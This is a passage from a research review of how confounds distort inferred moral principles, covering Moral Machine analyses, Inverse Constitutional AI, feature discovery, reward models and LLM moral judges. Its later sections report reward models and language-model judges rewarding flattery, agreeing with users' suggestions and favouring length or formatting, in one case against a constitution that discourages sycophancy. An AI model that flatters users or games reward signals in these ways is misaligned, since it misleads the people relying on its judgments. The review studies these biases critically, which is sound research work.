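The exact sizes are less certain than they look because they come from simulated experiments that treat a model fitted to Ono and Burden's data as the truth. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the original answers for all candidates together, they estimated +2.84 points with the Democratic distribution and −2.87 with the Republican one, and both confidence intervals included zero.

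They propose three designs for new experiments. The first draws whole profiles from the real-world distribution. Attributes then vary together again, since most Democratic profiles will be pro-choice, and a plain comparison of women with men would be confounded. To correct for this, they give more weight to profiles whose gender is unusual given their other attributes. The second design draws each attribute separately at its real-world frequency. A plain comparison then works, as long as the effect of gender doesn't depend on particular combinations of other attributes. The third gives each value of the attribute under study an equal chance and draws the other attributes from the real-world distribution.

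Moral vignettes often have no obvious real-world distribution to copy. For example, nobody knows how often a driverless car will have to choose between a doctor and a criminal. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend recalculating the AMCE under several plausible distributions. A principle that one attribute matters more than another is much more credible if the ranking holds under all of them.

### Fifteen million decisions and a neural network

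Weighting features can't help if nobody coded the right one. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a method for finding missing features and tested it on 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions, all between two groups of pedestrians.

The first three models were simple. The "Utilitarian" model gave each of the 20 characters a weight. The "Deontological" model had only two penalties, one for a side that the car must swerve to save and one for a side that is crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model combined the two and had 22 weights. All three used the logistic choice rule.

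The researchers also trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on the same information. Unlike the simple models, it could represent any combination of features. They trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The simple models did better with little data, but the network overtook them with more data, so the simple models were missing something systematic.

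| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 76.0% |
| Final simple model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Predicting the majority answer to each dilemma would have been right 80.4% of the time, but the majorities were calculated from the same answers used to score the predictions.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the simple model was missing by comparing its predictions with the network's. Researchers normally look at the dilemmas where a model's predictions are furthest from the data, but Agrawal and colleagues argue that this works badly in huge data sets. The average squared gap between a model and the data is the squared gap between the model and the true pattern plus the variance of the noise. Among very many dilemmas, some will have extreme noise, and these will dominate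 the list of largest gaps. The network is a better guide than the data once it has been trained on enough dilemmas for its own errors to be smaller than the noise. The researchers assumed that this was the case once the network began to outperform the simple model.

### A dog and three cats

In the dilemma with the largest gap between the Hybrid model and the data, the car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and a dog and three cats are on the other side. Of the 649 recorded answers, 99.4% were to kill the humans. The Hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network predicted 16.8%.

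Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with the same kinds of humans against the same number of pets and no crossing signals. Between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans in these dilemmas. The researchers concluded that the data for the odd dilemma were noisy and that the simple model shouldn't be changed to fit them.

The conclusion is surely right, but ordinary chance can't explain the anomaly. If the true rate were 20%, the rate in a sample of 649 independent answers would almost always fall between 15% and 25%. A recording error or a script that submitted the same answer hundreds of times seems more likely. The anomaly had little effect on the network's prediction because the network had learned from many similar dilemmas that contradicted it. The network would probably also miss a genuine moral exception that appeared in only one dilemma. But if an error or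 a confound affected many dilemmas in the same way, the network would learn it, and in the comparison it would look like a principle that the simple model had missed.

### The principles they added

The largest gaps between the Hybrid model's predictions and the network's involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, with the car heading for the human. Most people swerved to save the human. The Hybrid model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the extra weight it gave a human over a pet. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favors humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. Another cluster of gaps led them to a principle that favors the young over the old.

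They recognized that the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied both differences, and also added the other four: sex, fitness, status and number. In later rounds they added finer distinctions, such as doctors versus other humans, and combinations with the crossing signal and the car's path. They stopped when the simple model predicted about as well as the network.

They also tried a more conventional approach, starting with 1,562 features, including two- and three-way combinations, and repeatedly discarding those without a clear effect. The final model had 181 features and 75.8% accuracy, slightly below the Hybrid model with six added principles. Many of the remaining features are hard to interpret as morality, such as a penalty for a side that includes a man, a girl and a female athlete.

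The individual weights in Agrawal and colleagues' final model are easy to misread, even though they call the model entirely interpretable. A man's weight (0.339) is close to a dog's (0.333), and an elderly woman's (0.264) is lower than a cat's (0.285). The model still predicts that people will usually save humans, because the principle about humans and animals adds a separate weight of 1.034. Someone who copied only the character weights into a list of principles would get people's values badly wrong.

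The added weights have a similar problem. The principle about humans and animals has a general weight and two specific ones, one for when the car is heading towards the humans (0.828) and one for when it is heading towards the animals (−0.207). The general weight is almost exactly the difference between the specific ones, 1.035. The same relation holds, to within rounding, in all 21 groups of added features. This strongly suggests that the general feature contains no information beyond the two specific ones. If so, many different sets of weights would give identical predictions, and the fitting procedure determined which set was used, much as a penalty determines how weight is split between correlated features.

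### Three new experiments

Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three experiments to check patterns that they had found with the network. They recruited 2,086 people online.

In the first, people chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an elderly man or an ordinary man. The researchers crossed the type of human with the car's path and the crossing signal. People saved criminals less often than the other humans in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points in the published rates. Agrawal and colleagues call this "criminal dehumanization". That label seems too strong, since at least 63% of people saved the criminal over the dog in every version.

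The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, people were more forgiving when a child crossed alone than when an adult crossed with the child. The researchers suggest that people don't hold children responsible for breaking the law. They predicted a difference in four comparisons with illegal crossing and found a significant one in three. However, as printed, the supplementary table for the new experiment shows the opposite effect, though its column headings may have been swapped. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 71% of participants saved his side if an adult was present and 64% if not, compared with 52% and 64% in the Moral Machine data.

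The third experiment compared men with women and large people with athletes. When there was no signal and the car was heading towards the person people generally favored less, participants treated that person almost like a jaywalker. For example, 14% saved a man in the car's path rather than a woman, well below the 25% midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When a woman was in the car's path, the rate without a signal was close to the midpoint. All eight predictions in this experiment held.

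These small, crossed designs show that the effects do not come from how often the original program combined certain characters. But the researchers built the new dilemmas with the Moral Machine's design tool, so people saw the same type of picture and again had to choose a side. Any effect of that format would reappear in the new results.

### Principles or blocks?

The added principles about sex and age might partly reflect the blocks from which the program built its scenarios, though Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this. Most dilemmas with only men on one side and only women on the other come from the gender block, where the sides match in everything else. The feature "men against women" is therefore almost a label for that block, and its weight can absorb any mistake that the simple model makes there.

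Suppose 60% of players save the women whether one woman faces one man or five women face five men. A model that adds up individual weights can't reproduce this, because weights that give 60% for one against one give 88% for five against five. Adding a fixed bonus for the women's side in every such dilemma lets the model fit both cases. The bonus corrects for the model's false assumption that the preference grows with the size of the group, but it looks like an extra moral principle about sex.

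Players don't see which block a dilemma comes from, so the network must have found real differences in how they respond to the characters. The third experiment also found a clear preference for women in one-against-one dilemmas. The only doubt is whether people have a separate principle about sex, beyond the value they place on each character.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that having a person choose the new features helps keep out spurious ones, citing models that learned to recognize which hospital a medical image came from instead of the disease. But four of the six main principles in their own study came from the list of differences that the program's designers had varied, so human judgment is a weak safeguard against this confound. *Automated scientific minimization of regret for cognitive modeling* uses Centaur, a model of human cognition, to find gaps in the simple model, and a language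 model instead of a person to revise it. The paper tests this approach on choices between options with several attributes, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work on moral verdicts.

The Moral Machine data allow a better test. Agrawal and colleagues drew their test dilemmas from the same mixture of blocks as their training dilemmas, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned a principle or a block label. But one of the 13 scenarios in each session is completely random, which would give roughly a million random pedestrian decisions. A researcher could fit the model to the six blocks and then check whether the principle about sex improves predictions for random scenarios in which men face women but the groups also differ in size, age and occupation.

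## How language models turn a confound into a written principle

The neural network trained on Moral Machine decisions could respond to patterns that nobody had coded, but researchers still had to put those patterns into words. In a principle-extraction pipeline, a language model does this instead. It reads the cases themselves, so it can describe differences that no researcher would have listed as moral features, such as differences in wording or length.

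A language model may present a surface feature as a principle, such as "save the side with more women", or it may give a respectable moral reason for a choice that wording or position produced. The second error, a rationalized principle, is harder to spot because it sounds like a real moral principle. Nearly all the evidence on both errors comes from people's preferences between chatbot replies, not from moral verdicts.

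### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges replies by a written list of principles called a constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) runs this backwards. Findeis and colleagues start with recorded choices between two texts and look for the short list of principles that best reproduces them:

choose *c* to maximize agreement(*p*, *p*(*c*)), where *c* contains at most *n* principles

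Here *p* is the recorded choices, and *p*(*c*) is the choices a language model makes when given the list *c*. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, and *n* is usually 5. This objective does not include people's reasons for their choices, so a surface rule that reproduces the choices counts as a complete success.

The pipeline first gives a language model one pair of texts at a time, with the chosen text marked, and prompts it for rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. The prompt includes instructions to focus on differences between the texts, with writing style as one example. Two moral cases can differ in the number of victims, the verb, the length and the pronoun at once, so one choice isn't enough to determine which difference mattered. The model also never receives the whole set, so it can't detect that the pronoun changes along with the type of harm. Findeis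 and colleagues tried showing five pairs at a time, which raised agreement on two of their four test datasets and lowered it on the other two.

Some proposed principles are too specific to a single pair. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the pipeline in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, one proposed principle favored replies that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They point out that later steps filter the proposals but don't rewrite them, so the final principles can't be better than the ones first proposed.

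Next, the pipeline groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one at random from each group. If a group contains eight versions of "don't use people as a means" and two of "don't push people", the pipeline has a one-in-five chance of keeping the rule about pushing. Henneking and Beger instead kept the principle closest to the center of each group, and also asked for more general rules at the start. Agreement rose from 71.2% to 73.8% on data they had selected for clear preferences, but barely changed on ordinary data about harmless replies (60.65% before, 60.55% after). The principle at the center is the most typical proposal, so choosing it doesn't help much if most of the proposals name the surface feature.

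A language model then applies each surviving principle to each pair without seeing the recorded choice. It decides whether the principle favors one text, favors the other, or doesn't apply. These answers determine the principle's coverage and accuracy, which gives an advantage to principles that are easy to apply. In the set of 100 vignettes, the means rule was 90% accurate and the second-person rule 86.8%. Any model can recognize the second person, but deciding whether a death serves as a means is harder. If the model gets the means question wrong in 10% of the vignettes, the measured accuracy of the means rule falls to 82%. The second-person rule scores higher once that error rate exceeds 4%.

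Errors of this size are realistic. Clifford and colleagues had language models apply the same principles to the same pairs of chat replies more than once. When a model judged a principle applicable both times, it favored the same reply in only 80.5% of cases.

The last step discards principles that are wrong more often than right and, by default, those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and returns the top *n*. For AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between chat replies, Findeis and colleagues used 65 training pairs, so a principle could meet the 10% minimum by applying to only seven. A principle unrelated to the choices has an even chance of being right on most of the seven. With many candidates, some such principles will pass by chance.

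Without testing and filtering, agreement fell on all four datasets, in one case from 86.7% to 51.7%. But these steps remove principles that fit the choices badly, so a principle based on a confound that closely tracks the choices can pass.

Surface rules did get through. On AlpacaEval, three of six runs returned a principle in favor of verbose or redundant replies, and the best-scoring list began with one about "redundant information". Findeis and colleagues later tested a very similar rule on all 648 pairs, using a different model to apply it. The rule covered only 7.3% of them, about 47 pairs, and was right on 44.7% of those. With so few pairs, the rule might still describe something real, but its place at the top of the best list was not good evidence for it. A broader rule in favor of overly long replies did better, and was right 57% to 58% of the time on two larger datasets where it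 applied to nearly every pair.

The selection of pairs can also create a confound. Findeis and colleagues asked why people born in one region liked the language model Mistral-7b more than other people did. They extracted principles from 30 pairs in which someone from this group had preferred Mistral's reply, and the principles mostly favored concise replies. The researchers suggest that the group strongly prefers concision. But Mistral wrote the chosen reply in every pair, so a principle favoring any other trait that distinguished its replies from those of the other models would have fit the choices equally well. Pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral's reply would help separate their preferences from Mistral's writing habits.

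### Filtering the rule about women

The rule "save the side with more named women" shows how a confound can do well at every stage. In the rough estimate for the whole Moral Machine, it had about 40% coverage and 76% accuracy, although the imaginary players ignore sex. The table compares it with the three rules the players follow, assuming each of those applies only in its own block.

| Principle | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
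|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the side with more named women | 39.8% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 20.3 points |
| Save humans over pets | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7 points |
| Save the person of higher status | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7 points |
| Save the larger group | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7 points |

ICAI ranks the rule about women first, so if the final list is limited to three principles, it leaves out one of the real ones.

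The mistake comes from scoring principles one at a time, not from the objective itself. Scored alone, the rule about women gets credit for choices that the other rules already explain. The three real rules together reproduce 75% of these players' choices if the model guesses wherever no rule applies, while a list that replaces one of them with the rule about women reproduces no more than 70%.

ICAI+, the refinement that Clifford and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs. In most of their experiments it discards principles with an accuracy below 0.55, and the minimum coverage is 0.02 or 0.04. The rule about women, with an accuracy of 0.76, passes easily and would also clear the strictest accuracy threshold they used, 0.60. ICAI+ also rewrites mediocre principles, usually those with an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.65, but it would leave this one unchanged.

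An unlucky start could still eliminate a principle based on a confound. In the procedure Clifford and colleagues outline, the accuracy check begins once a principle has applied to more than four pairs and repeats as the answers come in. A principle with a true accuracy of 76% has about a one in five chance of failing at some point. But a sound principle with the same accuracy runs the same risk, so such eliminations don't protect against confounds in particular.

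The rule might also look worse than it should. Clifford and colleagues tell the model to answer "None" only when a rule can't apply, and otherwise to pick the better fit. If the model guesses whenever both sides have the same number of named women, coverage rises to 100% and accuracy falls to about 60%. The rule still passes the usual threshold but then qualifies for rewriting.

Rewriting could make matters worse. The language model gets examples where the principle failed and where it succeeded, and has to add conditions or exceptions that fix the failures. Suppose it adds that the principle doesn't apply to ties, or to groups that differ only in sex. The second exception switches the principle off in the gender block, the only place where the program tests it fairly. Yet the result looks like a great improvement, with coverage of 23% and accuracy of 94%.

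Clifford and colleagues then build the final list by repeatedly adding whichever principle most improves a majority vote on the training data. On its own, the rule about women would match about 60% of these players' choices, counting guesses, compared with 58% for each real rule. The procedure would therefore add the rule about women first and keep it, because it never removes a principle once chosen.

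This assumes that the language model proposes the rule at all. It probably would at some point, since "save the woman" is an obvious rule for a case with a female executive and a homeless person. But a model might avoid proposing it because it sounds sexist, and that could lead to the opposite error.

### Respectable reasons for arbitrary choices

The instructions for proposing principles make models likely to rationalize annotators' choices. Findeis and colleagues tell the model which text the annotator selected, but not whether it originally appeared first or second. If the annotator picked a text because it came first, the model can't name that cause but still has to suggest a rule. Clifford and colleagues always show the preferred reply as Response A and ask which features make one text superior to another. This wording implies that people chose for good reasons.

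Testing will remove many of the resulting principles. If the options are in random order, choices based on position don't favor any particular content, so a reason invented for one pair will be right only about half the time on the others. But if every dilemma in a set lists "do nothing" first, and 60% of people pick the first option whatever it says, the principle "don't intervene" has full coverage and 60% accuracy, and would pass the usual ICAI+ threshold. It also resembles the familiar view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that it came from the layout.

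Clifford and colleagues add a copy of each pair with the replies swapped. This is a sensible precaution against position bias in the model that applies the principles, but it can't correct cases where a person chose a reply because of its position.

The most direct evidence of rationalization comes from a small experiment by Findeis and colleagues. They built ten pairs for each of three arbitrary preferences, about pets, T-shirt colors and ice cream flavors. The induced principles recognizably stated the preferences for cats and lemon ice cream, but stated the color preference less reliably. The best-scoring list mentioned the color blue, but also its "calming and versatile nature". In the lowest-scoring list, the only principle about clothes favored "stability and confidence in clothing choice" and didn't mention color.

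Findeis and colleagues describe the underlying rule as a preference for green over blue. This description probably has the colors reversed, because the best list matched 96.7% of the choices with two principles in favor of blue, which would hardly be possible if the labels favored green. Either way, the true rule was about color and had nothing to do with stability or confidence.

The texts may have contributed to the error. A language model had written a one-sentence argument for each shirt, and the arguments for blue may well have mentioned calm or versatility more often than the arguments for green did. If so, the stated reason varied with the color, as a moral reason can vary with a pronoun. The reason seems to have been a poor substitute for the color here. The lowest-scoring list matched 22 of the 30 choices, while a list that got every pet and ice cream choice right and guessed the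 shirts would match 25 on average. If the reason had tracked the color more closely, the list would have scored better and the error would have been harder to detect.

This was a toy example with an old model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it shows that rationalized principles can occur but not how often they do.

A model can also give the same property a flattering or an unflattering name. The AlpacaEval list with a principle favoring redundant information also had one favoring "detailed information and context", and both may describe longer replies. One of ICAI's two standard sets of instructions tells the model that the annotators were looking for bad samples, whether or not this is true, and asks for rules that name a bad trait. Whether a principle sounds flattering therefore depends partly on the instructions the model was given.

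Sometimes one sentence contains both a surface rule and a justification for it. In an example from Clifford and colleagues, the original method returned a preference for bullet points "for clarity". After refinement, the list contained a preference for bullet points and numbered steps "for enhanced readability". The choices can show at most that people picked replies with bullet points, so the stated purpose is a guess, though it may be correct.

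Judging principles by how ethical they sound won't solve this problem. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which aims to learn principles from people's reasons and values, proposes evaluating them partly by moral grounding, the extent to which ethical rigor informs a principle. Criteria like this are reasonable for choosing rules an AI system should follow, but they can favor a less accurate description of people's judgments. "Harm as a means is wrong" has far better moral grounding than "second-person cases are wrong", yet it is the worse description if people were reacting to a pronoun.

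### Who applies the principles

A list of principles doesn't determine a choice when two of them conflict or none applies. Clifford and colleagues therefore distinguish the model that proposes the principles, the model that applies each one to each pair, and the "executor", which combines the results into a choice. ICAI normally uses a language model as the executor. A simpler executor chooses the reply that more principles favor.

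Clifford and colleagues compared the two with six language models on three collections of chat preferences.

| | Original ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a language model as executor | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy with a majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two executors | 73.4% | 78.4% |

If the two executors made unrelated errors, their accuracies on the original principles would lead them to agree on about 53% of the pairs. They actually agreed on 73.4%, but still disagreed on more than a quarter despite using the same written principles.

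Clifford and colleagues partly blame the original principles, which were often narrow and about surface form. One list included avoiding unnecessary spacing and using more specific hashtags. After refinement, the principles dealt more with correctness, completeness and following instructions, but this apparently large change raised the language model's accuracy by just one percentage point. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a language model can make up for weak principles with its own background preferences, which improves the score without making the list a better explanation.

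Other results support this. Henneking and Beger gave a language model a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats over dogs, and asked it to reproduce choices about harmless replies. The model matched 56.6% of the choices with this list and 60.65% with one that ICAI had extracted from the same kind of data. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the choices in AlpacaEval with no list and 68.5% with an extracted one.

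Language models already have a great deal of information about common moral views, so a model that would reject pushing the man off the footbridge without any principles may give the same verdict with almost any list of principles in its prompt. A researcher who credits the list for that verdict could accept a confounded principle that had no effect on it. Comparing the model's score with the list to its score with no list, or with an irrelevant one, gives a much better idea of what the principles contribute.

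Different models also apply the same principle differently. For the original ICAI principles, pairs of models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both models applied it, they favored the same reply in 72.2% of cases. Refining the principles barely changed agreement on the reply, which rose to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell slightly, to 80.9%. (Clifford and colleagues' list of contributions gives 73.0% for the original principles, but their detailed results show that this figure belongs to the refined ones.)

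Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this disagreement to real differences in how models interpret the text, which may overstate those differences slightly. A single model disagreed with itself in 19.5% of cases, so only about 8 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models go beyond ordinary inconsistency. Differences between models remain without GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, but average agreement on the original principles rises from 72% to about 75%.

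Both sources of instability are a problem for a researcher looking for confounds. "Save the side with more women" could be 76% accurate when one model applies it and 60% when another guesses at ties, even though the verdicts and the principle are the same.

### Finding features before looking at the choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. They then describe each difference using a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from only a few features at a time. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair.

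A language model names each feature after seeing five pairs in which the feature is strong. To check the name, another model uses it to label up to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if those labels correlate with the feature's actual values. They use people's choices only after this check, when they fit a logistic regression for each feature to predict the choice from that feature and the difference in word count.

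The order of these steps removes one cause of rationalization. The language model names features without relying on which reply people preferred, so it isn't inventing a reason for their choice. The features also show which differences a dataset contains. If every pair in a moral dataset had the same number of victims on both sides, for example, no analysis of the choices could show whether that number matters.

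Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In one, from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, formatting such as headings and lists raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points at equal length, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. Across the datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four features per pair.

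Some annotators in one dataset explained their choices. A language model judged that at least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference suggests that the features capture things people notice. But the test is lenient, since inactive features matched a third of the time, and people's explanations of these choices may be no more reliable than their justifications of trolley verdicts.

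Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure whether the features cause the preferences. They control only for length and estimate each feature's effect separately. In the set of 100 vignettes, this method would give the pronoun a large estimated effect even if people reacted only to harm as a means. Controlling for length would change nothing if the vignettes were all the same length.

The autoencoder might represent "uses someone as a means" and "addresses the reader directly" as a single feature, because it can use only about four features per case and the two properties nearly always occur together. The language model would then have to name that feature from five examples, most or all of them second-person means cases, and could name it after either property. Checking the name on new cases wouldn't help much, because both names would fit 96 of the 100 vignettes. Three outside researchers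 rated all 47 of the predictive features they examined as interpretable, but a feature can be interpretable and still have the wrong name.

### Tests with known principles

The best way to measure these errors is to start with choices whose cause is known and see what the pipeline returns. The T-shirt experiment did this on a small scale. Henneking and Beger ran a more ambitious test with five principles from the original work on constitutional AI. They took rejected replies from a harmlessness dataset, had GPT-4o rewrite each one to follow one of the principles, and labeled the rewrite as preferred. The list of principles that the original ICAI method extracted then reproduced 92% of the choices in a separate test set.

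The design has its own confound, because GPT-4o had rewritten every preferred reply and none of the rejected ones. A rule based on GPT-4o's style, such as a preference for more polished wording, could also have scored very well, so this result is weaker evidence that ICAI can recover the true principles than it appears.

Henneking and Beger also had a language model rate how similar the extracted list was to the true one, on a scale from 1 to 10. ICAI's list scored 5.0 and their best version 5.4. But the true list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the pipeline found the right principles.

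A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no experiment that tests which principles a language model extracts from moral vignettes with a deliberately planted confound, although one may exist. Error rates from chat data may not apply to moral vignettes. Chat replies vary widely in length and formatting, but vignette writers can hold both constant, so surface rules may be less common in a carefully written moral set. Rationalized principles could well be more common, because a language model has been trained on many arguments about killing, duty and fairness and will produce a plausible reason for a trolley verdict more easily than for a preference between two T-shirts.

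## Surface cues in moral classifiers, reward models and language-model judges

A principle-extraction pipeline produces written principles, so a reader can object to the mistaken ones. Other models return only a label or a score for each case, and a rule about pronouns can shape their output without anyone seeing it. If a researcher then derives principles from labels shaped this way, the confound is present from the start, even if every later step works perfectly.

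This problem is usually called shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't the one its designers wanted it to learn. A classifier trained on the 100 vignettes could learn to detect whether each death serves as a means, or it could look for the word "you", which is far easier and gives nearly the same answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) mentions a well-known example from outside ethics: in language-understanding tasks that involve two texts, models often rely on how many words the texts share.

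### Giveaway words in moral datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues already knew about shortcuts when they released ETHICS, an early, large collection of short scenarios with moral labels, in 2020. They included a hard test set made by adversarial filtering, which removes examples that trained models classify easily, on the assumption that many of them contain giveaway cues. Models did much worse on the hard set.

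That drop is difficult to interpret, because filtering removes easy examples regardless of why they are easy. One ETHICS scenario reads "I smothered the crying baby in my arms" and is labeled "unacceptable". A model might classify it correctly by reacting to the word "smothered", or because the act is so plainly wrong that any sensible method would.

Moral Stories (Emelin et al., 2021) targeted giveaway words more directly. Each story contains a norm, an action that follows it and an action that violates it. For their lexical-bias split, the researchers listed the words most strongly associated with moral or immoral actions and put the stories with the fewest of these words in the test set. A classifier that relied on the listed words would then have few of them to use. But this kind of split only controls for individual words, so a classifier could still rely on length or sentence structure.

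Much of the later research takes verdicts from general-purpose language models instead of training a classifier. Splitting a dataset doesn't help much with these models, because the researcher doesn't control what was in the model's training data. The newer studies mostly change the text of a case and check whether the verdict changes.

### Reward models: length, format and flattery

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies. Developers train it on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one, then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Reward models usually use the logistic choice rule, with the two replies' scores in place of the two sides' totals.

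Longer replies are over-represented among the chosen replies in preference datasets, according to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores can turn a slight skew toward length into a large one. If annotators pick the longer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, a reward model that learns this perfectly will score the longer reply only 0.2 points higher. But a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring reply will choose the longer one every time.

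Length is only partly a shortcut, since a longer reply may be more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. Both made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer reply.

Format can have a similar influence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preferences for lists, emojis and other stylistic markers as pervasive in preference models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures such biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, bold-text markers and exclamation marks. A model could use any of these counts as a surface rule without understanding the reply.

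*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour flattery by adding a suggested answer, sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect, to the user's message and checking how often the model still prefers the correct reply. All five reward models showed a statistically significant bias towards the user's suggestion, though the four newer ones did much better than the older one.

A language-model judge may reward flattery even when instructed not to. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma chose between replies guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight, so reading only the constitution would have given the wrong idea of how the judge behaved.

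All of these measurements come from chat data, and the flattery test in *One Bias After Another* needs questions with a correct answer, which disputed moral cases don't have. We therefore can't infer from them how large the biases would be in moral verdicts. Still, a reward model comparing two written answers to the footbridge case, one for pushing and one against, may score the longer answer higher, or the one that agrees with the user, and this would look like a moral preference.

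### The same quarrel, told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, tests verdicts directly. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A separate language model then wrote 11 altered versions of each post, which changed a trivial detail, changed the point of view or added a persuasive remark. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave 129,156 judgments in total, assigning fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declining to give a verdict.

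| Type of change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |

In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgment was stable under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Four models judged two versions of each dilemma, so each had eight chances to flip this way. If one flip was enough to count, ordinary inconsistency would account for some of the 37.9%. The average flip rate of 24.3% is probably a better measure of the effect's size.

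The change of pronoun doesn't seem to be the main cause. The original posts are in the first person, yet a first-person rewrite without the forum's vocabulary flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for a third-person rewrite. Most of the effect may therefore come from the missing vocabulary, the new closing question, the rewriting itself or the evaluation prompts, which the researchers adapted to the format. Both rewrites made the models more likely to blame everyone or no one, rather than a single person. If the models judged one type of conflict mostly from posts and another mostly from neutral summaries, a learner could conclude that the second type is usually nobody's fault.

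Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits to be within the models' normal inconsistency, because three runs on an unchanged post failed to agree in 8.3% of cases. But three runs have more chances to disagree than the two verdicts compared after an edit. A single new run differs from the usual verdict between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. That would put normal inconsistency at roughly 3% to 5.5%, so trivial edits probably do have a small effect. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose three runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases, while surface edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts.

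Persuasive remarks didn't always shift verdicts in the direction expected from flattery. The share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when narrators reported that other people blamed them, and by 1.9 points when narrators insisted on having done nothing wrong.

The researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the posts the same. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message changed 22.5%. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into the same categories. The models found the narrator at fault in 9.2% of these replies, compared with 38.2% under the usual instructions.

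They conclude that the instructions matter more than anything else they tested. Some of this difference may come from the sample, because the tests of instructions used equal numbers of cases from four verdict categories. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The sample therefore contained a far larger share of cases likely to flip whatever the researchers changed.

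### Trolley prompts, one change at a time

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. Their trolley prompt said "You know the Trolley Problem", asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study, then changed one aspect of the prompt at a time. One version reversed the order of "Yes or No", another described the scenario instead of naming it, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible.

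The table shows how often three of the four models answered "yes" to sacrificing one person to save five, with 100 requests per prompt for each model.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: lever / push | GPT-4o-mini: lever / push | o3-mini: lever / push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 0% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 2% |
| "No or Yes" | 14% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 100% / 2% |
| Scenario described | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 71% |
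| "Morally permissible" | 99% / 0% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 53% |

GPT-4o approved pulling the lever in 14% of its replies and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%, so it didn't usually reject pulling the lever. If a researcher discarded the unclear replies and refusals, the approval rate would rise to about 45%, and GPT-4o would look undecided about a case that it approves almost every time when the prompt describes it.

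Himmelreich calls the reworded trolley prompts semantically equivalent, but replacing "should I" with "morally permissible" changes the meaning. People also give very different answers about what someone may do and what they must do. GPT-4o-mini's answers could be consistent, because pushing the man could be permissible even if the user shouldn't do it. But a simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer "yes", since it did so about the lever even in a version where "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings.

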